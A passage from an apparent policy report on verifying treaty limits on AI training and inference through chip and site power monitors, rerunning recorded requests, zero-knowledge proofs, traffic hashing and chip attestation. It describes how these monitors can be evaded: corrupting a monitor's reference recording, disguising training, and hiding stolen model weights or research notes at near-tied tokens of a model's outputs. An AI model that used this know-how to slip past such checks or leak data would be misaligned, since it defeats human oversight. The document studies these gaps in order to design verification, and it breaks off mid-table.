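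A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can fail without the verifier noticing. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may then classify training as normal. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. Detection of the best-hidden training run fell to zero. Extra alarms on declared work might have revealed the problem, but the monitor raised none.

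The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording and later test the monitor with known training. In another silent failure, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would have exposed the problem. After the 18-window corruption, however, the monitor missed the hidden run but still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed the same test. The test therefore has to include training that is as hard to distinguish from the declared work as anything the operator might try.

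References can also go out of date. A reference recorded on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, so the verifier should record references over several days. A new model or a change in the serving software might require another recording.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran non-AI calculations that the operator had not declared, the monitor's alarm was on almost the whole time. Inspectors would still have to find out whether the cause was a treaty violation, an urgent repair or an honest mistake in the declaration. They also can't tell from the absence of an alarm which model was running. All the AI work in Kimpson's tests used one model design, so the results don't show whether the monitor would detect an unapproved model answering users in place of the approved one.

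A classifier may transfer badly even between similar chips. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. One labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but missed the best-hidden training run entirely.

The tests were also much simpler than the workload of a real data centre. Kimpson's model has 168 million parameters, while DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion for each token, about 220 times as many. Large services divide a model among many chips, and the work on each chip changes with demand. A test on one H200 can't show whether a reference from one chip would fit thousands of others, whether one sensor could distinguish several chips at work, or how much declared work a reference would have to cover when an operator serves dozens of models. Gargiulo and Kulp used larger models, with 4 to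 21 billion parameters, but they also recorded only one chip.

The coil in both studies responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure the total energy that the β calculation needs. A verifier that wanted to know both the amount and the kind of computation would need a second instrument.

### Watching the whole site

A meter on a building's power supply would avoid the need for a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then slow down together while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference requests start and finish at different times, so they usually produce no regular rhythm.

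Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal in October and built a detector that follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a billing meter that records hourly totals would be too slow.

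Of eight ways tested to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid it much of the time. The strongest version hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of runs when it combined evidence over a day. The false-alarm rate for the whole observation was about 0.1%. A verifier running a fresh test each day at the 86 sites in Epoch AI's public catalogue might therefore expect one false alarm every 12 days, which is far more manageable than thousands of alarms from individual chips.

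In a small experiment, training with the strongest version of this disguise also took 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version took 267% more, and within six hours the detector caught every simulated run that used it. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

The main weakness is that the site data are simulated. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real power traces. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference part. Large batches of inference and a chip's power controls can both repeat in a regular cycle. If the agreement permits some small training runs, they will produce regular cycles too, and the detector can't measure the size of a run.

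Settling these questions requires power readings from a real cluster, taken by an external meter, while it trains and while it serves users. Tests on one chip aren't enough, because the much larger swings at a full site come from many chips pausing together. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because there were no other chips to wait for.

Batteries or other energy storage could remove the signal by smoothing the site's demand. An operator may have a legitimate reason to install them, since large swings in demand can cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could put its meter between the storage and the chips, but if the storage is inside the racks, it would again need many meters close to the hardware.

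The method also applies only to training in which the chips work in step, so it might miss the low-communication methods that could get around a limit on network speed.

Ansari also warns that the physical signatures of training and inference may converge. Even a perfect detector would correctly classify a site's work as inference if the site were generating practice attempts for training at a hidden site, so inspectors would have to trace where the outputs went.

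## Checking that the declared inference is what ran

Power readings can suggest that a chip was running inference, but they can't show which model it ran or whether the operator's records of the work are true. A verifier can test those records by rerunning some of the requests, by asking for a mathematical proof of the answers, or by relying on statements that the chips sign.

### Running a sample again

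Recomputation means running a sample of recorded requests again and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones. It has five steps:

1. For each request, the operator records the model, the text that went in, the text that came out and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. The operator sends the verifier a hash of each record, which is a short string calculated from the data. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so the operator can't change the record later. The verifier can't read the record from its hash.
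3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching records and the model to a secure facility. Computers there check the records against the hashes and run the requests again.
5. The facility tells the verifier whether the tokens match, and nothing else.

The seed matters because a model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to choose one. If "cat" has a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, a random number of 0.72 falls between 0.6 and 0.9, so the software picks "dog". The seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the model, the input and the seed should get the same answer.

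Some methods compare values from inside the model without using the seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a dishonest provider can defeat these methods by writing any text it likes, running the declared model over that text and submitting the resulting values, which will match. A provider that chose its own seeds could also cheat, by trying different seeds until the answer happened to carry a hidden message, so the two sides would need to generate the seeds together.

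A rerun takes less chip time than the original run. The facility already has the recorded answer, so the model can process all of the answer's tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. According to Rinberg and colleagues, chips typically process 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second this way.

### Why honest runs differ

Running the same request twice doesn't always give the same tokens, even with the same seed, because computers round their results and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. An AI chip splits long sums among many circuits, and the way it splits them can depend on how many other requests it is handling.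 The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

Operators can avoid this by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. DeepSeek has reported a minimal loss of speed from doing so, and the American company Thinking Machines has reported a loss of about 5%. The loss could be larger on the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to serve customers.

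Without such software, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Rinberg and colleagues studied this for a hacked server that smuggles out a model's parameters inside ordinary answers. When two tokens are about equally likely, for example, the server could choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. Their method estimates how likely an honest run with the same seed would have been to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones.

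On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise have sent. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is below 1 in 100 according to the paper's abstract, but 1 in 10,000 according to its list of contributions. That is a large difference for a service that generates billions of tokens a day.

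A follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest reruns differ. For each model, it compared 250 honest responses with a rerun on a trusted server:

| Model | Tokens that differed | Responses with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
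| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

A verifier that required an exact match would have rejected most honest answers from three of the four models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also set the earlier detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, and it raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 responses. This was a harsh test, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the detector's results over time.

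The follow-up's monitor accumulates evidence over many responses. Honest reruns often differ when two tokens are nearly tied (10% to 40% of the time in the closest cases) but hardly ever when one token is clearly ahead (less than 0.1%), so the monitor gives more weight to differences where one token is clearly ahead. Its score starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor above 1 when a response contains more suspicious differences than honest responses usually do, and by a factor below 1 otherwise. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs, provided that the prompts, the model and the serving software remain like those used to calibrate it. The monitor would need frequent recalibration if an operator changed its software every week.

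When the attacker did not know the seeds, the monitor caught every simulated attack, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knows the seeds can make its changes look like rounding differences by hiding data only where tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught this attacker within 250 responses, even when the attacker hid 0.03 bits per token. This result is more relevant to a treaty, because the suspected cheat would be the operator, which knows its seeds.

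At 0.03 bits per token, the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's service generated in a day could carry about 640 megabytes of hidden data. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model this way would take more than four years, and longer monitoring might expose the leak. But ten kilobytes, enough for several pages of research notes, would take less than two seconds. Recomputation can therefore make it hard to smuggle out a newly trained model, but not to smuggle out the conclusions of secret research by AI agents.

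It is much better at catching an operator that substitutes a cheaper model. In a companion study cited by Rinberg and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly, from 300 output tokens, whether a provider had secretly switched to a version of the model with 4-bit numbers. That may be the more important test for an agreement that permits only approved models.

### How many requests to check

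If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

As with inspections of registered chips, the chance of detecting misreporting depends on the size of the sample, not on the total it is drawn from. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of the total is misreported and 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one case.

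The check takes little computing. If each of the 3,200 requests had 88,000 tokens of input, the median in the AgentX coding sessions, the facility would have to process about 280 million tokens. That would take 28 chip-hours at the rate DeepSeek achieved, or about 100 at the rate SemiAnalysis measured on the H100. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day.

However, the formula holds only if the verifier recognises every false record it picks. If rounding differences hid half of the false ones, the verifier would need 6,400 checks to have the same chance. The formula also counts records rather than computation. An operator could put its false entries among the longest requests, so that 0.1% of the records accounted for a much larger share of the chip time. The verifier could counter this by making each record's chance of selection proportional to the computation it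 declares.

Whether a 0.1% error is tolerable depends on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% is 100 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about five months to perform 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The verifier could draw a new sample every day, so an operator that cheated for that long would almost certainly be caught.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

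Sampling can't find work that the operator left out of its records. Cankaya and colleagues propose making such omissions harder by hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Their device sits on the links between the site and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is unencrypted.

First, the device removes places where the operator could hide a message. The sender of a packet can choose some header values fairly freely, such as port numbers, and can also encode information in the precise time of sending. The device replaces the free values with random ones and changes the timing. The two sides generate the random numbers together using a "coin-flip" protocol. In a typical version, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals it, and they then combine the two numbers, so neither side can control the result.

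Then the device hashes the contents and sends the hash to the verifier. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to supply data that match it. A secure facility runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and checks whether it gives the recorded outputs. If an operator sent out the results of undeclared work, the verifier would have a hash that the operator couldn't explain.

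Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The link that carries hashes to the verifier passes through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that gives the operator a copy of the light. The operator can use this copy to confirm that only the expected hashes leave. An optical isolator prevents the operator from altering the verifier's copy. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. They intend the design to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more.

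The design depends on several assumptions:

- Inspectors monitor the building, so that no data can bypass the device by another cable, a radio or a disk in someone's pocket.
- The site mainly serves language models to outside customers.
- The operator keeps all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires.
- Separate rules limit outgoing data that nobody can check by recomputation, such as readings of chip temperature.

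Storage could be a burden. Services that display an answer as the model writes it may send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes. At DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens a day, storing the wrappers would take 34 terabytes a day, or about 12 petabytes a year.

Keeping the text also conflicts with promises to customers. A provider that deletes requests under a zero data retention agreement can't supply them when the verifier asks. The parties could exempt those customers' requests, but then an operator might label its own secret work as coming from them. Or the provider could keep an encrypted copy that only the secure facility can open, but that would no longer be zero retention.

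The device's main limit is that it blocks the results of undeclared work from leaving but does not directly stop the work. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the network inside the data centre, which could capture the numbers that servers exchange during a computation. A customer's prompt can also contain anything, including instructions for a hidden job. The hidden-message calculation shows that an answer of a few pages could leave inside normal replies.

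The device therefore fits a ban on training better than a cap on inference. A secretly trained model is useless to someone outside until its parameters leave the building, and these may take up terabytes. But a hidden team of research agents can do valuable work while sending out very little data. In a working draft for MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya asks engineers and specialists in international policy to point out mistakes in the wider plan, so some of these weaknesses may be fixable.

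### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular input. The prover first publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a hash of its parameters. For each request, the prover records every step of the computation and encodes the record so that a mistake in any step would change a large part of the encoding. The verifier can then detect a false record by checking a few random places in the encoding. Extra randomness in the encoding keeps those places from revealing the parameters.

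Rinberg and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that proofs were impractically slow, taking hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the researcher Bing-Jyue Chen described at the workshop how several groups had been bringing proofs closer to a practical speed. It calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

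In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a possible part of a toolkit for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, for which an earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also produced proofs. The figures below come from 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report, and from Pogorelec:

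| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Tokens per request | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Time to make a proof | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone; 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 gigabytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

The difference in hardware explains part of the gain in proving time, but not why the proof is about 5,000 times smaller. FlashProve needs 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which lasts for about 16 million requests. It proves that Maverick selected the right active parameters, and it proves only the computation that uses them.

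The often-quoted speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, confirming that it was the model's highest-scoring choice. The rate was therefore one checked output token every nine seconds. 孙 reports that the proofs took no measurably longer when the researchers checked every token of the reply. This raised the rate to 39.1 reply tokens a second, which implies replies of about 360 tokens.

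FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times the chip time that vLLM, the program used for ordinary serving, took to read the requests. This comparison leaves out the time spent writing answers. Writing takes more chip time per token than reading, so the overhead would be smaller relative to the total chip time of serving long replies.

Proving every request would still be far too expensive. Proving one in a thousand would add between 7% and 9.5% to the chip time for reading, which a large company could afford but would notice. It may not need to do even that much, because the chance of catching false records depends on the number of checks and not on their share of the traffic. The next table compares the chip time for a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, using Maverick requests of 1,024 tokens:

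| Share of false records | Checks | Recomputation | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 320 | less than a minute | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 7 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 0.01% | 32,000 | 1.2 hours | 83 hours |
| 0.001% | 320,000 | 12 hours | 830 hours |

Even the last row amounts to only about 35 H100s running for a day. The verifier would also have a manageable load. For 3,200 proofs, it would download 60 gigabytes and take about 15 hours to check them one after another on a 24-thread machine.

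Agents are a bigger problem, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request and the median request in the AgentX sessions was 86 times that limit. A start-up called Attestable announced a competing system in August with a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but that is still less than a fifth of the median.

FlashProve also proves results for a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The vLLM test ran an 8-bit floating-point version, and the two versions would sometimes choose different tokens. An operator would have to serve customers with the version used in the proofs, or the verifier would again have to tolerate honest mismatches.

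Proofs protect secrets better than recomputation does, because the parameters never leave the operator's machines. FlashProve also hides the intermediate values, though not the model's overall design. But whoever checks a FlashProve proof has the prompt and the reply, which is fine for a customer who wrote the prompt but not for a foreign inspector. For a treaty, engineers would have to extend the proof to cover hidden text that matches a hash on file, or have a computer in a secure facility check the proof.

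The verifier also has to trust the mathematics and the software. The developers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and published two verifier programs, one in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, and people have to audit the prover by hand. Both sides would want an audit, because an error in a verifier program could let a false proof through and an error in the prover could leak the operator's parameters. The system relies on hash functions, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers.

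FlashProve is a research prototype. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. In November 2026, it took a few seconds to produce a proof that had recently taken hours, so its limits on length could ease well before any treaty needs it.

### Chips that sign for their own work

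Hardware attestation would avoid both reruns and proofs. When a secure chip starts work, built-in circuits calculate a hash of the software it has loaded and sign the hash with the chip's secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Protected memory stops the machine's owner from reading or changing the data during the work, which keeps customers' text private. The method could cover every request because it doesn't repeat the computation.

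Nvidia's H100 already offers attestation, but its protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. That exclusion is reasonable for a company renting chips from a cloud provider it mostly trusts. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat may be a government that owns the building and can take chips apart for months. If it extracted one key, it could sign statements about software that never ran.

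Rival states have a further reason to doubt each other's chips. To verify an American data centre, China would have to rely on keys and circuits from an American company. A Chinese operator using the same chips would worry that the protected circuits were sending its secrets to Washington. The United States would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei.

Inspecting the chips may not settle these doubts. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a function in a circuit design that the chipmaker bought from another firm, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or replace one piece of silicon inside the package. The owner couldn't fix any of these with a software update.

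Recomputation requires less trust of this kind because it concentrates the problem in one small facility. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, the checking server is separate from the machines that serve customers, so it can be slower and simpler. The two governments could run each sampled request on one American and one Chinese chip and compare the answers. A hidden flaw in either chip would make the answers differ, though a small enough difference could pass for rounding. They would still have to shield the room in case one of the chips could transmit what it processed.

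### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs can both show that a recorded output came from a declared model, but verifying a cap also requires evidence that the operator ran nothing else. 孙 describes one of Anthropic's suggested uses, in which a provider proves that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. Proofs of this kind establish only a minimum for how much inference ran, so they don't show that the operator stayed under a cap.

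Confirming every token in DeepSeek's published day of service, for example, would have accounted for only about a tenth of the computation the chips could have done at their peak rate. Much of the rest was probably lost while the chips waited for memory, but checking the answers can't establish that, and even the best power-meter methods leave some room for covert compute. For the same reason, Lui describes recomputation and proofs as working alongside separate measures that account for undeclared computation.

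Attestation comes closest to what verifying a cap requires, since a trustworthy chip could sign a complete log of what it ran and when it was idle. But every chip at the site would have to do this, and the two governments would have to trust hardware that neither can fully inspect.

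## Inference on private premises, small clusters and personal devices

Inspectors can use meters, reruns and proofs only at sites they know about. Models also run on servers in hospitals and law firms, on small clusters in universities and on gaming computers at home. An agreement would have to count the inference on these machines, or set a limit that still works when some inference is not counted.

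### Why inference scatters

Inference requests, unlike the steps of a training run, don't depend on each other's results. Machines in two countries can answer two people's questions without exchanging any data. They can also split a thousand attempts at one task between them, since the operator only has to compare the results at the end. Ord therefore expects growth in deployment inference to reduce the need for single huge data centres.

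MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. If a state put 16 at each of 1,000 addresses, they would process 768 billion tokens a day at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek R1, 2 million tokens per chip-hour. DeepSeek's whole service handled about as many in one day in February 2025.

DeepSeek did this with about 1,800 chips, though, while the scattered sites would need 16,000. Cached input and slower replies explain part of the difference. Serving many users in one place explains another part, and it matters more for the newest models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. It has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 of them per token. In a batch of 56 tokens, each expert therefore handles one token on average (56 × 16 ÷ 896 = 1), so batching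 saves almost none of the work of fetching experts from memory. A batch needs about 3,600 tokens for each expert to handle an average of 64.

A company with a few dozen users can't fill such a batch. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving K3 to customers, according to the cloud company Northflank. A secret operator running hundreds of agents at once could get some of the same benefit, but only if the agents shared a cluster.

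### Fitting one copy under the threshold

A cluster also needs enough memory to hold the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes its model as the first open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the model takes 2.8 terabytes. At half a byte (4 bits), it should take 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron, because the files keep some numbers in longer formats. Nvidia notes that Moonshot used 4-bit parameters from the fine-tuning stage of training onwards, so the 4-bit version is the original and not a degraded copy.

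The table shows the fewest chips whose combined memory can hold K3, with their rating in H100-equivalents in brackets:

| Chip | Memory | Chips at 4 bits | Chips at 8 bits | Copies within the limit, 4 bits | Copies within the limit, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 (20) | 35 (35) | 0 | 0 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 (12) | 20 (20) | 1 | 0 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 (15) | 10 (25) | 1 | 0 |
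| H20 | 96 GB | 17 (2.6) | 30 (4.5) | 6 | 3 |

These are minimums, and they leave little memory for users' text. Spheron suggests 32 H100s or a server with eight B300s. The B300 server has memory to spare, but it counts as about 20 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the limit. Sixteen H200s are exactly at the limit and would hold one copy comfortably.

An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so an unmonitored site limited to the equivalent of 16 H100s could hold 106 H20s. Limiting the site's memory to the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have would close this gap, because that is too little to run K3 on any chip.

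However, smaller models come close to the largest one. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives K3.1 Pro, a successor of the same size, 341 points on an index of general ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets 324 with 552 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gets 320 with 180 billion. If an operator compressed them to 4 bits per parameter, perhaps losing some accuracy, 16 H100s could hold four copies of the DeepSeek model or eight of Alibaba's. It is hard to say what a gap of 21 points means in practice, but a threshold that excludes only the largest model would still allow models that score almost as high.

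### How far small machines trail the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, which cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests.

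These data end in August 2025, before long agent runs became the main use of frontier models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has newer figures, from September. On a widely used index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed one. The best open-weight model that could run on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that could run on one graphics chip was 23 points behind. Open-weight models of any size became able to complete tasks of a given length about four months after closed ones did. A report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, puts the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

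Open-weight models may be further behind on work that involves a lot of text. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. This matters for agents because they build up long histories as they work.

Even if the lag stays constant, small machines keep getting more capable. If the compute needed for a task fell threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use for training, work that takes 16 H100-equivalents today would fit on one in about two and a half years. If it fell fivefold a year, this would take less than two years. Prices for a given benchmark score have fallen at least that fast, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), though partly because of competition and cheaper hardware.

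### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Open-weight models improved over the same period.

Small clusters hold only part of the other 29%, which is roughly 6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. About 2 million of those are in China. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centres, enough for about 650,000 H100-equivalents if each needs 1.3 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. That leaves around 3 million, or 15% of the total. Other cloud companies and AI developers own much of this, so clusters on private premises probably hold far less.

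Nobody has a precise figure, because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners. Gaming cards and laptops would also add to the total. Epoch AI assumes that only about 16 million of the 20 million chips sold were running at the end of 2025, and that the rest had yet to enter service. An inspector comparing sales records with working chips would have to account for these 4 million before concluding that any were missing.

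### Ways to shrink the remainder

The parties could lower the threshold for registration. If all 3 million H100-equivalents sat in clusters of 16, there would be about 190,000 sites. Visiting each once a year would take around 750 inspectors, if each inspector visited one site per working day. A threshold of one H100-equivalent would add many more sites, including university laboratories and small firms, which would have to do paperwork for a machine that costs about $30,000. An even lower threshold would mean inspecting people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

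A register of company servers would be less intrusive if it recorded only the chips and their addresses. Many organisations run models on their own premises so that no outsider sees their clients' files, and logs of use would defeat that purpose. The parties could avoid logs by assuming that every registered chip runs 24 hours a day and counting its full capacity towards the national cap. This would protect privacy but overstate the use of servers that sit idle at night. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could exclude data centres with few AI chips after checking the owners' reports. They also warn that a cheating state would spread its work across many sites, so relatively small sites may need monitoring.

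Limits on releasing weights would target models instead of machines, but they would come too late for models already published. Moonshot put K3's weights online on 27 July under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run them, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The files fit on one two-terabyte disk, and a one-gigabit connection can copy them in about three and a half hours. A downloaded copy works without contacting Moonshot, so the company can't switch it off. An owner who promises to delete it can keep another copy that looks like any other file on a disk. Users also build new models from published ones (more than 170,000 from Alibaba's Qwen, 凤凰网 reports), and an inspector looking for the original files would miss these new models.

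To cover future models, a limit would have to bind more countries than the United States and China. In October the French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Restricting open-weight models would harm competition and research more than privacy, although organisations that need to keep their data in-house would lose access to better models. Customers would also lose cheap alternatives. In one web-design test in the Hugging Face report, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the price per output token. Models above 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), so a size limit would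 leave most downloads unaffected. But it would also exempt models like LG's 32-billion-parameter model, which matched the frontier of seven months earlier.

Controls on new chip sales are easier to enforce, because there are few manufacturers. Sellers could register every buyer of a chip with more than a certain amount of memory. Businesses would face delays and have to disclose purchases that might interest rivals. If the rule covered gaming cards, it would also create a list of millions of private buyers. Some would be film studios and engineers who use the cards for work unrelated to AI. The rule would not cover chips sold before it took effect.

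The last option is to leave some compute uncounted and subtract an estimate of it from the cap. If the parties wanted to hold the world to 20 million H100-equivalents and thought that 3 million were uncounted, declared sites would share 17 million. This does not reduce anyone's privacy, but honest operators get a smaller allowance because of capacity that others use. Each government would also have a reason to claim that the other's uncounted share was larger than its own.

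### What a small hidden cluster could do

Open-weight models are now good enough for a hidden cluster to do valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. The next table estimates how many H100s several uses would need, at 2 million tokens per chip-hour. It assumes that an hour of skilled work takes 5 million tokens, in line with AISI's finding that hour-long tasks take millions. The other token counts are illustrative.

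| Use | Tokens a day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 attempts a day to break into a network, at 50 million tokens each | 750 million | 16 |
| Tailored scam messages to a million people a day, at 1,000 tokens each | 1 billion | 21 |
| Reading the messages of 50 million people, at 1,000 tokens each | 50 billion | about 1,000 |
| Eight hours' work by each of 100,000 researchers | 4 trillion | about 83,000 |
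| Eight hours' work by each of 10 million office workers | 400 trillion | about 8 million |

The estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, since K3 needs more computation per token than R1 and better software would reduce the number of chips. But the rows differ by much more than that. A single cluster at MIRI's threshold could support a hacking team or someone seeking help with a weapon, while mass surveillance would need about 65 such clusters. Automating a large part of an economy would take more chips than the entire remainder.

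Scattered inference could defeat any cap. Scher and colleagues, who argue for tracking down existing chips, say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. An unmonitored remainder of 1% would have been 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for every use in the table except the last.

Most capacity sits in large sites, so the remainder is tolerable for uses whose effect depends on their total volume. If declared sites held 17 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and an agreement halved their use, worldwide use would fall by more than 40% even if nobody found any hidden chips.

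Large research programmes are the hardest case. Spreading 83,000 H100s over clusters of 16 would take about 5,200 sites and $2.6 billion in chips, which a large state could afford. But each site needs staff, power and deliveries, which could expose it. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 1 − 0.999^5,200, or more than 99%. Using fewer, larger sites would reduce that risk, but satellites and inspectors could find them more easily. The state could also rent time on clusters that companies own legally, so there would be no secret buildings to find.

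The second view therefore seems the better basis for a cap on total inference, as long as nobody expects the cap to prevent hacking, fraud or weapons work by small groups. That may soon change. If the compute needed for a given task fell threefold a year, the research programme in the table would need about 9,000 H100s after two years, or fewer than 600 clusters.

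## Combining the checks into an agreement between rival states

Every available check has a gap that a determined state could exploit. Chip registers miss hidden chips, power meters give poor estimates of how much computation ran, reruns test only the work an operator recorded, and inspectors can't visit every small cluster. Rival states would therefore have to combine several checks, so that a state that got past one would probably fail another.

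### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier checks that the models and outputs are what the operator says they are, and that they meet the agreement's rules. For undeclared work, it checks that known data centres have no unexplained capacity, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Six layers of evidence could support these checks, and each could in principle cover all four tasks if fully built:

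| Layer | What it does | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
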